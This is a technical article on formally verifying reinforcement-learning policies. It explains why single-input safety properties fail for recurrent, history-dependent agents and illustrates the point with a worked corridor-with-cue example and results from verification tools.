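# Verifying reinforcement-learning policies whose decisions depend on history: why single-input properties fall short and what could replace them

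## Policies, memory and what a verifier checks

Neural-network verification tries to prove, rather than test, that a trained network never produces certain outputs. In the standard case, the network is an image classifier that takes one picture and returns one label, and the verifier proves that no small change to the pixels can change the label. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour over many trials to collect more of it. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing the next action, which is now usually a neural network.

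Researchers have applied verification tools for classifiers to policies, mostly by checking one decision at a time. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) noted in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that most verification work concerned single calls of a network and left out the sequence of decisions a policy makes. But a policy may make thousands of decisions, each of which changes what the agent meets next, and a policy with memory can respond differently to the same input. An engineer may therefore learn little about the agent from a proof about one decision.

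### States, observations and histories

The usual model of the environment is the Markov decision process. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, write it as a tuple ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩. S is the set of the environment's possible states and A is the set of actions. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R(s, a) is the reward, and γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. The process is called "Markov" because the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy for such a process maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. Typically, a neural network outputs a score for each action and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Each action affects the next state, so the policy and environment form a closed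 loop, which produces a run s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on.

An agent that receives the full state does not need memory. Under partial observability, such as when the agent relies on a lidar or a camera, it receives only an observation, and many states can produce the same one. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must cross a grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Obstacles occupy about a fifth of the cells, and the agent observes only the cells next to its own. Two cells far apart can have identical surroundings but require different moves, so the agent has to use the path it took to tell them apart.

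So the policy has to take the history as its argument, the sequence of observations and actions up to the present step. A history grows with every step, while a network has a fixed number of inputs. Recurrent neural networks get round this with a hidden state, a vector of fixed length that the network updates at each step:

h_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t−1) + b)

Here x_t is the current input (for an agent, the observation), h_(t−1) is the hidden state, a vector carried over from the previous step, W_x and W_h are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and σ is a nonlinear function such as tanh or ReLU, where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. A further linear layer turns h_t into action scores. The input and hidden state change from step to step, but the weights stay the same. LSTMs and GRUs, the gated variants that practitioners favour, have a more complicated update but still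 combine the current input with what was carried over from the previous step. Mazouni and colleagues call agents with recurrent networks stateful and those with ordinary feed-forward networks stateless.

A hidden state consisting of a single number is enough to show the effect of memory. Let both weights be 1, b = 0 and h_0 = 0, with ReLU as the activation. The inputs 1 and then 2 give h_2 = 3, while 0 and then 2 give h_2 = 2. Suppose the agent turns when h exceeds 2.5 and otherwise drives forward. It then turns after the first history and drives forward after the second, although the latest observation is 2 in both. This is the intended effect of memory. The hidden state does lose information, however: the inputs 3 and then 0 also give h_2 = 3, and from that point on the network cannot distinguish that history from the first one.

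### The single-input property

A feed-forward policy has no memory and is simply a function f from inputs to outputs. Verifiers usually check a single-input property of such a policy, which Marzari and colleagues call step-wise. The property is defined by a triple ⟨f, X, Y⟩, where f is the network, X is a region of inputs, and Y is a set of forbidden outputs. A counterexample is an input x in X with f(x) in Y, and the property holds when no counterexample exists.

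Their running example is a robot that maps lidar readings and the direction of its goal to three scores, y_0 for forward, y_1 for left and y_2 for right. An obstacle stands straight ahead. X contains the nominal readings for that situation together with every set of readings that differs from them by at most some ε in each coordinate, which is how the property accounts for bounded sensor noise. The robot must not drive forward, so Y contains the outputs in which forward wins or ties: y_0 ≥ max(y_1, y_2). (The survey prints the opposite ordering, max(y_1, y_2) > y_0, in the place of Y. That describes the safe outputs, and by the survey's own definition of a violation the inequality has to point the other way.)

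The triple does not include the transition function P. The verifier needs only the network and two sets, not a model of the world, so tools built for image classifiers work on policies without modification. This is also why safety and robustness can be the same question here. If the policy turns left on the nominal readings, then "no reading within ε makes it choose anything but left" is the same kind of robustness claim that people check for images.

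The best-known benchmark of this sort is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the aircraft states, and five outputs, the lowest of which determines the advisory. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 186 ACAS Xu checks in the field's annual contest, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. When the benchmark was new, such checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

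Entrants to the contest receive their queries in a common language, VNN-LIB. Each query lists constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and the solver decides whether any input satisfies them all. The constraints describe a counterexample, so "unsatisfiable" means the property holds. The first version of the file format assumed one network with one input and one output, so anyone with a question about several networks, or several applications of the same network, had to merge them into one model file beforehand. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption.

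### Searching and bounding

A verifier can search for a counterexample or compute bounds on the network's possible outputs over X. A toy version of the robot illustrates both methods. Its one input, x, is the obstacle's offset from dead ahead, nominally 0. The network has two hidden units, a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). The forward score is y_0 = a + b, so it rises as the obstacle moves to either side. The left score is fixed at 1.5 and the right score at 1, so forward is forbidden when y_0 ≥ 1.5.

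Searching means trying individual inputs. With noise of up to 2 in either direction, trying x = 2 gives y_0 = 2, which violates the property. With noise of up to 1, the inputs −1, 0 and 1 give 1, 0 and 1. None of these violates the property, but that doesn't prove it holds for the inputs in between.

Bounding passes the whole region through the network at once. With noise of up to 1, x lies in [−1, 1], so a and b each lie in [0, 1] and y_0 lies in [0, 2], which extends past 1.5. The true range of y_0 is [0, 1], because a and b are never positive together. Interval arithmetic treats a and b as independent, so it produces an over-approximation, which is easy to compute and contains every output that can occur, but here also contains some that cannot.

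| Noise on x | Interval bound on y_0 | True range of y_0 | Outcome (forbidden from 1.5 up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] | holds, by the interval bound alone |
| up to 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | holds, but the interval bound cannot show it |
| up to 2 | [0, 4] | [0, 2] | violated, for example at x = 2 |

The verdict is safe when the output bound and Y have no point in common, because the bound contains all the true outputs. Marzari and colleagues define their bounding test the other way round, with a violation exactly when the whole bound lies inside Y. That condition is sufficient for a violation, because every input in X then fails, but it is not necessary, because a policy can fail at one point of X and behave well on the rest. When the bound lies partly inside Y and partly outside, as in the middle row, the result is inconclusive and the verifier has to tighten the bound.

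One way to tighten the bound is to split the region. On [0, 1], b is always 0, so y_0 = a, which lies in [0, 1]. On [−1, 0], a is always 0, so y_0 = b, which also lies in [0, 1]. The output stays below 1.5 on both halves, so the property holds. Branch-and-bound does this systematically. It splits the region, bounds the output on each piece, discards the pieces that pass, and splits the others again. A verifier can also use better bounds. If l < 0 < u, then ReLU(v) is at most u(v − l)/(u − l) for every v in [l, u]. For the toy network, this gives a ≤ (1 + x)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels x and gives y_0 ≤ 1 without splitting. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 contest, combines linear bounds of this kind with branch-and-bound.

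Most entrants both search for counterexamples and compute bounds on the network's outputs. SuperSimple, which its developer entered as a deliberately minimal baseline, first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient. It then tries two rounds of linear bounds and returns "unknown" if neither method gives an answer.

A verifier is sound if it never passes a system that violates the stated property, and complete if it always reaches a verdict and is right when it reports a violation. SuperSimple's bounds are sound, but the tool is incomplete because it can stop without reaching a verdict. Another entrant, SobolBox, samples the input region, optimises from the most promising points, and declares the property proven if none of the outputs it found are in Y. This search can miss a dangerous output, so its developer fairly describes those verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.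 Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one.

A sound verdict holds only for the arithmetic the solver assumes. Many solvers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every operation. Roy and colleagues judged it impractical to declare such solvers non-compliant, so VNN-LIB 2.0 requires whoever writes the query to permit real arithmetic explicitly by declaring the variables as type "real".

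### Why exact answers are expensive

Splitting eventually settles every question about a ReLU network. Each unit has two linear pieces, and once the verifier has fixed which piece every unit is on, the network is a linear function and is easy to check. However, a network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2^300 combinations of pieces to check. Over a small region X, most units stay on one piece, which leaves far fewer combinations.

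Unless P = NP, no exact verifier can be fast on every network. Guy Katz and colleagues argued this in 2017, in the paper that introduced the solver Reluplex, by turning 3-SAT into a verification query. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause of a logical formula, where each clause has three literals, such as "p or q or not r". The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, so the unit ReLU(r − p − q) equals 1 when this example clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network has one such unit per clause, and its output is 1 minus their sum, which reaches 1 exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. A few more units penalise inputs strictly between 0 and 1, which are neither true nor false. If the property forbids an output of at least 1 with zero penalty, any counterexample is a satisfying assignment of the formula. An exact verifier that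 was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and with it every other problem in the class NP.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) corrects how the original proof handles real-valued inputs and shows that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with only one layer and simple specifications. The contest includes a set of these encoded formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, to test the verifiers themselves, since the organisers already know the right answers.

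NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Many practical instances are easy, but many others are still hard. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness checks of six image classifiers that had been trained to make certification possible. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per check, it ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%, and on 14% for the worst network.

### Recurrent networks, unrolled

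A recurrent network does not fit the triple directly, because its output depends on h_(t−1) as well as on x_t. The common remedy is to remove the recurrence by fixing a number of steps T and writing out T copies of the update in a row, so that copy t takes in x_t and the hidden state from copy t − 1. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) describes each time step as a layer of a feed-forward network whose layers all share their parameters. Everything in the previous two subsections then applies to this unrolled network.

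People nearly always check the unrolled network for robustness. They fix a nominal input sequence and a starting hidden state h_0, allow each input to deviate from its nominal value by at most ε, and bound the final output. Marzari and Marchesini state this as a recursion. X_t is the interval of radius ε around the nominal input at step t, H_0 contains only h_0, and H_t contains every hidden state that the update can produce from a state in H_(t−1) and an input in X_t. An extra linear layer maps the hidden state at the final step T to a margin that is positive when the output is acceptable. The network is robust if the smallest margin over H_T is positive.

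Their worked example uses the one-number network from above, with nominal inputs 1 and 2 and ε = 1. The first input, and therefore h_1, lies in [0, 2]. The second input lies in [1, 3], so h_2 lies in [1, 5]. The margin in the example is h_2 itself, and its minimum is 1, so the network passes. The agent that turns when h exceeds 2.5 would turn on the nominal sequence, where h_2 = 3. But readings of 0 and 1 are within the allowed error and give h_2 = 1, so the agent would drive forward instead. With ε = 0.2, h_2 stays in [2.6, 3.4] and the decision to turn is safe. An error in the first reading matters as much as one in the second, because the memory carries it forward.

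The memory also carries slack in the bounds from one step to the next. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, study this in sequence classifiers. They certify a sequence when the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other class's score. In their example, one hidden unit at step 1 has an input between −0.04 and 0.09. At an input of 0, the line that bounds ReLU from above is about 0.028, while ReLU itself is 0. The recurrent weights propagate this gap into every later step. The correct class ends with a lower bound of 0.18 and a rival class with an upper bound of 0.21, so the verifier cannot certify the input, even though it is robust.

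They again split at zero, one unit at a time. In the illustration, which uses invented numbers, the two branches give 0.23 against 0.19 and 0.27 against 0.17, so both pass. Because each split can double the work, they choose which units to split by ranking them by estimated influence on the score. They split the earliest of the selected units first, since a tighter bound at step 1 helps at every later step. In experiments on image and pen-stroke sequences, the method certified more inputs than bounding alone but took longer to run.

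Recurrent networks still receive less attention than feed-forward ones, as *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) notes. Three of the top five tools in the 2026 contest list recurrent networks as a supported architecture, but the organisers' benchmark overview, which gives the network types for each benchmark, includes no recurrent ones.

After unrolling, the verifier still checks the same kind of claim. The T inputs form one long input, the T intervals form one region X, and the verdict concerns one evaluation of one large network. The user must specify the nominal sequence beforehand. This is not a problem for Lin and Hong's classifiers, because naming a digit does not affect the next pen stroke. But when a robot turns left at step 1, its lidar readings at step 2 change, and the interval X_2 does not change with them.

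## How a single-input verdict and the agent's behaviour come apart

The robot's fixed lidar interval is one case of a wider mismatch. In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues wrote that classical verification deals with static inputs, but a reinforcement-learning agent's correctness depends on the histories its policy produces and on its interaction with the environment. The survey's table lists only three methods as multi-step, meaning they analyse runs, and the rest as step-wise.

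Earlier papers raised parts of this complaint. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a specification for such an agent has to cover many invocations of the network. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) noted that this makes the input region and the forbidden outputs much harder to define. The survey adds that the safety of a recurrent policy depends on which hidden states its histories can produce. Marzari and colleagues leave open how to define a verification objective that is faithful to decisions that depend on history.

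### What would make a verdict faithful

They do not define "faithful", but the idea can be made exact. Let R be the set of runs that the closed loop can produce under the stated assumptions, such as the possible starting situations and the largest sensor error. Let V be the set of runs that violate the requirement. A faithful objective then has to pass three tests:

- A pass excludes real violations. If the verifier passes the agent, no run belongs to both R and V.
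- A fail points to a realisable violation. The reported counterexample is part of some run that belongs to both R and V.
- A reported number has a meaning in deployment. If a tool reports 2%, someone can name the quantity, for example the share of runs that end in a collision, given a stated distribution of starting situations.

The first two tests are useful only together, because an objective can avoid false passes by failing every agent, or avoid false alarms by passing every agent.

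Soundness and completeness concern whether the verifier's answer about the stated property is correct, while faithfulness concerns how well that property represents the agent's behaviour. A sound and complete verifier can therefore give a correct answer that still misleads the engineer about the agent, and a faster or tighter solver won't help.

Some tools, such as Amir and colleagues' verifier whiRL 2.0, already handle part of this problem. whiRL 2.0 searches for violating sequences of k steps that may start in any state. If it finds one that does not start in an initial state, the result is inconclusive because the agent might never reach that state, so the tool tries again with a larger k. A single-input verifier treats all inputs in X alike, whether or not the agent can reach them.

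### A corridor with a cue at the start

The T-maze is a standard test of memory in reinforcement learning. An agent sees a cue, walks down a corridor, and at the far end must turn to the side the cue indicated. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) credits the task to Bakker and gives a version with three-digit observations. The agent observes 011 or 110 at the start, 101 throughout the corridor and 010 at the junction, so only the first observation shows which turn is correct. A correct turn earns a reward of 4, a wrong turn earns −1, and either ends the episode.

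The following version is a constructed illustration, and none of its numbers come from a published experiment. The agent starts with h_0 = 1 after a left cue and h_0 = −1 after a right cue. It then takes n identical steps forward and updates its memory at each one:

h_t = 0.9 h_(t−1) + e_t, with |e_t| ≤ 0.05

The agent's memory follows the recurrent update from the previous section, with W_h = 0.9, W_x = 1, no constant and no nonlinearity. The corridor reading is nominally 0, and e_t is the sensor error at step t. At the junction, the agent turns left if h_n is positive and right if h_n is negative. Without sensor errors, the memory shrinks by a tenth at every step but never changes sign, so the agent always turns correctly.

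### The same observation after either cue

A single-input property for the junction needs a region X of junction readings and a set Y of forbidden actions. After a left cue the wrong action is to turn right, and after a right cue it is to turn left. The reading is the same in both cases, which leaves four possible choices of Y:

| Forbidden at the junction | Consequence |
|---|---|
| right | rejects the correct turn after a right cue |
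| left | rejects the correct turn after a left cue |
| both | no agent that turns can pass |
| neither | every agent passes, even one that ignores the cue |

None of them expresses the requirement. The verifier has not made an error here, since there is no correct query to give it.

*Learning What to Memorize* (2021) uses the established term "perceptual aliasing" for states that look alike but may need different actions. Researchers usually discuss aliasing as a difficulty for the agent, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a theorem about this difficulty. The theorem concerns two histories with the same last observation, and a bet that pays off with probability at least 1/2 + γ after one and at most 1/2 − γ after the other. A policy whose memory is the same after both histories must respond to both in the same way, so it makes errors on at least one. A property written over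 observations has the same defect, because it forbids the same actions after both histories.

The same problem arises for safety shields, which block unsafe actions while the agent is running. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, start from a shield that maps each true state to a set of allowed actions. When the agent cannot see the true state, they define the shield on whole histories instead. It then allows an action only if, given the history, the action is acceptable with probability at least β in the worst case over the perception error rates they consider possible.

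If both cues are equally likely and the shield uses only the junction reading, each turn is acceptable with probability 1/2. Under the shield's rule, a threshold above 1/2 blocks both turns, and a lower one allows both. If the shield also uses the history, and the cue in it is unambiguous, the correct turn is acceptable with probability 1 and the wrong turn with probability 0.

In the corridor, the agent must walk forward after either cue, so an agent that has forgotten the cue still satisfies a single-input property that requires walking forward. *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap, in bits, between what the current action requires and what memory must hold. In one of its tasks, a robot sees which side to grasp and which slot to use, then waits, grasps and places. While the robot waits, its current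 action requires no information about either cue, but its memory must hold 2 bits. After the grasp, it must hold 1 bit until the placement. In the corridor, the current action requires 0 bits and memory must hold 1 bit.

Trained agents often lose those bits. Li and colleagues also ran unmodified memory benchmarks, and 87 of 192 runs met their standard, which required sufficient memory and a success rate of at least 0.99. Reliability fell as the delay grew, and none of the 32 runs that had to hold two or three bits for 100 steps met the standard. Checks on the individual waiting steps could not have detected these failures, because the agent does not need the cue until later.

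### A pass that accumulated errors can break

Suppose the engineer avoids the first problem by checking the two cues separately. After a left cue, the agent must turn left. Marzari and Marchesini write that people who verify recurrent networks typically check a single transition by perturbing one fixed input and bounding the effect on the output. Here that means setting h_(n−1) to its error-free value, 0.9^(n−1), and letting only the last reading vary by up to 0.05. The lowest possible value of h_n is 0.9^n − 0.05. Since 0.9^28 ≈ 0.0523, this value is positive, and the agent passes, for every corridor of up to 28 steps.

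In deployment, however, every reading can be wrong. An error at step t shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each later step, so it contributes 0.9^(n−t) e_t to the memory at the junction. If every error is −0.05, the total is −0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9^(n−1)), which equals −0.5(1 − 0.9^n). The memory of a left cue becomes negative when 0.9^n < 0.5(1 − 0.9^n), which simplifies to 0.9^n < 1/3. Since 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349 and 0.9^11 ≈ 0.314, errors can reverse the turn once n is at least 11.

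| Steps n | h_n after a left cue, no errors | Lowest h_n, error in the last reading only | Lowest h_n, errors in every reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.540 | 0.386 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.299 | 0.023 |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.264 | −0.029 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.072 | −0.318 |
| 28 | 0.052 | 0.002 | −0.421 |
| 29 | 0.047 | −0.003 | −0.429 |

For corridors of 11 to 28 steps, an agent can pass the check and still turn the wrong way. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the hidden state before the last step has its error-free value, which nothing guarantees in deployment. Estimating how often errors would combine to cause a wrong turn requires an assumption about their distribution.

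Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be locally robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long horizon. This is compatible with a remark in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that certifying unchanged behaviour at every step also certifies an unchanged total reward. The two statements use different starting points for each step. In the corridor, the single-transition check passes at every step when each check starts from the error-free hidden state. To certify the total reward, each check would have to cover the hidden state the agent actually has after all the earlier errors. For n ≥ 11, such a check would fail at the junction.

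A memory that leaks at a constant rate is a crude model, and trained networks may do better or worse. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) tested how trained recurrent policies recover from a disturbance to the hidden state after it has settled into a repeating cycle. The experiments covered maze navigation and Procgen, a collection of video games. In two of the games, Bossfight and Bigfish, a disturbance could send the hidden state on a long excursion before it approached a stable pattern again. Each test added a single disturbance and left the observations otherwise unchanged, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of small errors at every step.

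A network whose hidden state returns quickly to a stable value after a disturbance would accumulate less error. For example, a second corridor agent could round its memory to 1 or −1 after each update, according to sign. No sequence of errors of up to 0.05 each could reverse its turn, however long the corridor. At n = 20, the leaky agent and the rounding agent both pass the single-transition check, but only the rounding agent is safe.

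### An alarm about memories that never occur

A more cautious engineer might check every hidden state in [−1, 1]. This interval is an inductive invariant: 0.9 × 1 + 0.05 is less than 1, so no update can leave it, and it contains every value the memory can hold. A pass over the whole interval would therefore be reliable, but the agent cannot pass this check.

With n = 5 and no sensor errors, the memory at the junction after a left cue is 0.9^5 = 0.590, and the agent correctly turns left. But the verifier also checks h = −0.3, at which the agent turns right, and reports a violation. No run produces −0.3 at the junction. The value −0.590 does occur there, but only after a right cue, when turning right is correct. With sensor errors, the memory after a left cue lies between 0.386 and 0.795, so the reported violation still cannot occur.

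The same thing happens with trained policies. Marzari and Marchesini verified ten agents on their 4×4 navigation grid, where the requirement was to avoid choosing an action that leads to a collision. They first sampled a million hidden states uniformly, whether or not the agent could ever have them. On average, 23.87% led to a violation. When they counted only feasible hidden states, identified by an exact test, the figure was 1.44%. The gap was smaller on the 8×8 grid, where the uniform sample gave 21.24% and their method, which uses a learned test of feasibility, still gave about 13%. Many of the violations found on that grid may well involve hidden states the agent can have.

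Working out which hidden states are feasible is hard. whiRL 2.0 can deal with a related kind of false alarm more easily. The user can tell it to ignore input fields that seem irrelevant, and if this produces a spurious counterexample, the tool returns to the original query with all the fields. An engineer who began by allowing any hidden values in [−1, 1] has no more precise query to return to until someone works out which hidden states are feasible.

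False alarms also distort any number computed from them. In the five-step corridor, half of the interval [−1, 1] leads to a right turn, so a tool that measured violations by volume would report a 50% violation rate after a left cue, even though no run fails.

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, introduced a measure of this sort for ordinary inputs, the violation rate, which is the percentage of the input area in which the policy breaks the property. They intended it for comparing models that earn similar rewards, and they state that it does not measure the true probability of a violation in typical execution, because the inputs in the area are not equally likely. The rate can understate or overstate that probability. A policy might break the property on 1% of the area but enter that part on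 every run, or break it on 20% of the area and never enter that part.

This makes some published comparisons hard to interpret. *Benchmarking Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Aquatic Navigation* (2021) found that violation rates and success rates were not necessarily related, even among the most successful models. On one property, models from one training seed had a violation rate of about 9.3% and models from another had 0%. The paper concludes that engineers need the safety analysis before deployment because the success rate misses these corner cases. That may be right, but the 9.3% could consist largely of inputs that the trained boat never meets, and the two figures don't show whether it does. Even the 1.44% above is a share of feasible hidden states rather than of runs, so a state that the agent reaches often counts as much as one that it rarely reaches.

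### Two problems that look similar

The three failures in the corridor occur without distribution shift, a familiar reason for a deployed system to behave differently from a tested one. Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two forms of shift. In the first, engineers collect data under one policy and deploy another, so the agent visits different states, although each state still produces its observations with the same probabilities. In the second, which they call deployment shift, those probabilities change, as they might if a camera's surroundings differed from those in the training images. Neither form occurs in the corridor, because the policy, the corridor and the bound on the sensor error are the same in verification and deployment.

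A badly chosen input region can also look like this problem. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) reports that it is not uncommon for agents to reach unsafe states that the hand-written regions left out. Whenever this happens, the paper adds a property that forbids the action the agent took within a fixed-size region around the unsafe state. This is sensible when a region is missing, but it would quickly go wrong at the corridor junction. One failure after a left cue would forbid turning right, and one after a right cue would forbid turning left, leaving the agent with no permitted turn.

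An engineer could also try to fix the false pass by widening X. If the last reading may vary by 0.5(1 − 0.9^n) instead of 0.05, the single-transition check gives the right verdict for every n. At n = 11 this means allowing an error of 0.343 in a sensor that is never wrong by more than 0.05. To choose that width, someone must first work out how errors build up over the whole walk, which leaves little for the verifier to compute.

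### Whether a better-written property would be enough

A defender of single-input verification could reply that the properties above were badly written, and that the engineer should include the hidden state in X because it is an input to the network like any other. There is good precedent for this in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021), which points out that a policy with finite memory can be modelled as memoryless if the memory becomes part of the system's state.

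This does resolve the first failure. The engineer writes two properties, one for each cue. The first forbids turning right in hidden states that can follow a left cue, and the second forbids turning left in those that can follow a right cue. The regions must be defined by the cue, not by the agent's memory. A similar-looking property, "If h is positive, do not turn right", holds in a corridor of any length because it only restates the agent's decision rule. The sign of h records what the agent remembers, which may differ from what it saw after enough errors.

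The verdict now depends on which hidden states the engineer assigns to the left cue. Using all of [−1, 1] brings back the false alarm, while using only the values within 0.05 of 0.9^n brings back the false pass. The correct region is every value within 0.5(1 − 0.9^n) of 0.9^n. Adding the hidden state to the input lets the engineer specify this region, but finding it still requires tracking the hidden state through the entire walk.

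Real systems that take their history as an explicit input have a similar difficulty. Aurora, a controller that Amir and colleagues verified, sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its feed-forward network receives 30 numbers, three statistics for each of the last ten decisions. A single-input property can therefore require that the controller not slow down after ten readings of excellent conditions. But two successive inputs share nine of their ten sets of statistics, and the newest set depends on the rate the controller just chose. whiRL 2.0 has to encode these links explicitly, because otherwise the verifier could combine inputs that never follow one another.

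The better reply is to unroll the network over the whole walk, as in the previous section, with h_0 = 1 and an interval of ±0.05 for each reading. This works perfectly in the corridor, where the check passes up to n = 10 and fails from n = 11, and each counterexample is a sequence of errors that could happen.

It works because the agent only walks forward, so nothing it does affects its next reading. Suppose instead that the agent keeps to the left side of the corridor while h is positive and to the right side while h is negative, and that the nearer wall shifts the reading by 0.05 towards that side. After a left cue, each reading lies between 0 and 0.1, so h can never become negative and the agent turns correctly in a corridor of any length.

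The engineer must fix the intervals in advance, so each one has to be [−0.1, 0.1] to cover both sides of the corridor. Errors can then add up to 1 − 0.9^n, which exceeds 0.9^n from n = 7, and the verifier reports a wrong turn. In its counterexample, the agent walks along the left wall but receives readings that only the right wall could produce. The check would pass with [0, 0.1], but that interval is correct only if the agent stays on the left, which depends on the sign of h and is what the check was supposed to establish. The range of each reading has to depend on the agent's previous action, and the triple ⟨f, X, Y⟩ has no component to express this.

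## What single-input checks can still establish

Many requirements, unlike the corridor agent's, do not depend on what happened earlier in a run. For example, the lidar robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is straight ahead, however the robot got there. If a verifier proves this for every reading in X, then no run contains a forward move on such a reading. The proof uses no model of the environment, so it still holds if the robot moves to a building that its designers never simulated. A proof about whole runs usually lacks this advantage because it relies on a model of the building.

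The claim matches the robot's behaviour only if the current input alone determines which actions are wrong and X contains every input to which the requirement applies. A memoryless policy that receives the full state often meets the first condition. In collision avoidance, for example, an engineer can work out which advisories would be dangerous from the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and specify them for each state.

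### What the tools can do

Single-input checks also have the best tools. Marzari and colleagues call these checks the most mature class of verification for reinforcement learning, and their survey compares solvers on policies rather than image classifiers. The policies are fully connected ReLU networks with discrete actions, and their tasks are aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), rejoining a formation in flight (Dubins rejoin), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Most solvers took similar times on ACAS Xu. On the other policies, solvers that compute bounds outperformed exact ones as the number of properties grew, and α,β-CROWN was among those that scaled well.

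An ordinary verdict establishes whether a bad input exists somewhere in X, while enumeration methods try to return all the bad inputs, the set {x in X : f(x) in Y}. Computing this set exactly is #P-hard, as is counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. On VCAS, a vertical collision-avoidance task, exact enumeration took 6,352 seconds. RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds with an approximation error of 0.06%. The table gives the share of the unsafe region that each approximate method found and the time it took.

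| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.65 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5% in 32.4 s | 76.5% in 2 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1% in 85.4 s | 76.5% in 12.2 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 78.7% in 656 s | 85.0% in 260 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

PREMAP's results have no approximation error, and the other two methods have at most 0.5%. But all three miss between a tenth and a quarter of the unsafe region. This coverage is enough to show an engineer where to collect more training data or where a shield should take over, but not to prove that the rest of X is safe.

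All of these benchmarks are open-loop, meaning that no action affects the next input. The inputs vary because of sensor noise. The results therefore measure how fast the tools check single-input properties, but not how often the outcomes of those checks match what the agent does. Marzari and colleagues could not run the same comparison for multi-step methods because that field has no standard benchmarks.

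### Properties over broad input ranges

Small regions are a practical weakness of many single-input checks. A check around one nominal reading leaves the other readings untested, and someone has to choose which readings deserve a check. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, call these checks point properties. Their alternative, a symbolic property, leaves the input x free over most or all of its operating range and compares two decisions of the same policy. For robustness, the requirement is

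|π(x + s) − π(x)| ≤ d for every x in X and every small change s,

where π(x) is the chosen action on a numerical scale and d is a tolerance. For monotonicity, s may only increase one input, such as the measured network speed, and the action must not fall by more than d. Nobody has to know the right action at x, which suits reinforcement learning, where training data do not label the right actions.

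To check such a property, they place two copies of the network side by side, one with input x and the other with x + s. For each pair of actions (i, j) that would break the property, they then ask whether the first copy can choose i while the second chooses j. If every answer is no, the property holds. The two copies form one larger network with input (x, s), so each question is still a single-input property that standard solvers can handle.

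One of the agents tested is Pensieve, which picks the quality of the next few seconds of a streamed video from six levels. The property checked is that a slight rise in measured speed should not make the quality drop by three levels or more. (The definition is worded as "more than" three, but the six pairs checked include gaps of exactly three.) With 600 seconds per query, the solvers settled most queries when each input covered 60% to 80% of its range, and ran out of time more often at 100%. A network with 27,142 parameters produced about 45% fewer timeouts than one with 103,174 and earned nearly the same reward during training, so an engineer who cares about verification could reasonably choose the smaller one. Some properties held at one point in training and failed after further training, so a proof has to be done on the final network.

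The most striking counterexample came from CMARS, which divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users. In a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 moved the allocation from 3 units to 29, in a model with 30 allocation levels. One solver settled all 210 robustness queries for this policy, and only two had a counterexample, so an engineer testing hand-picked inputs would probably have missed them.

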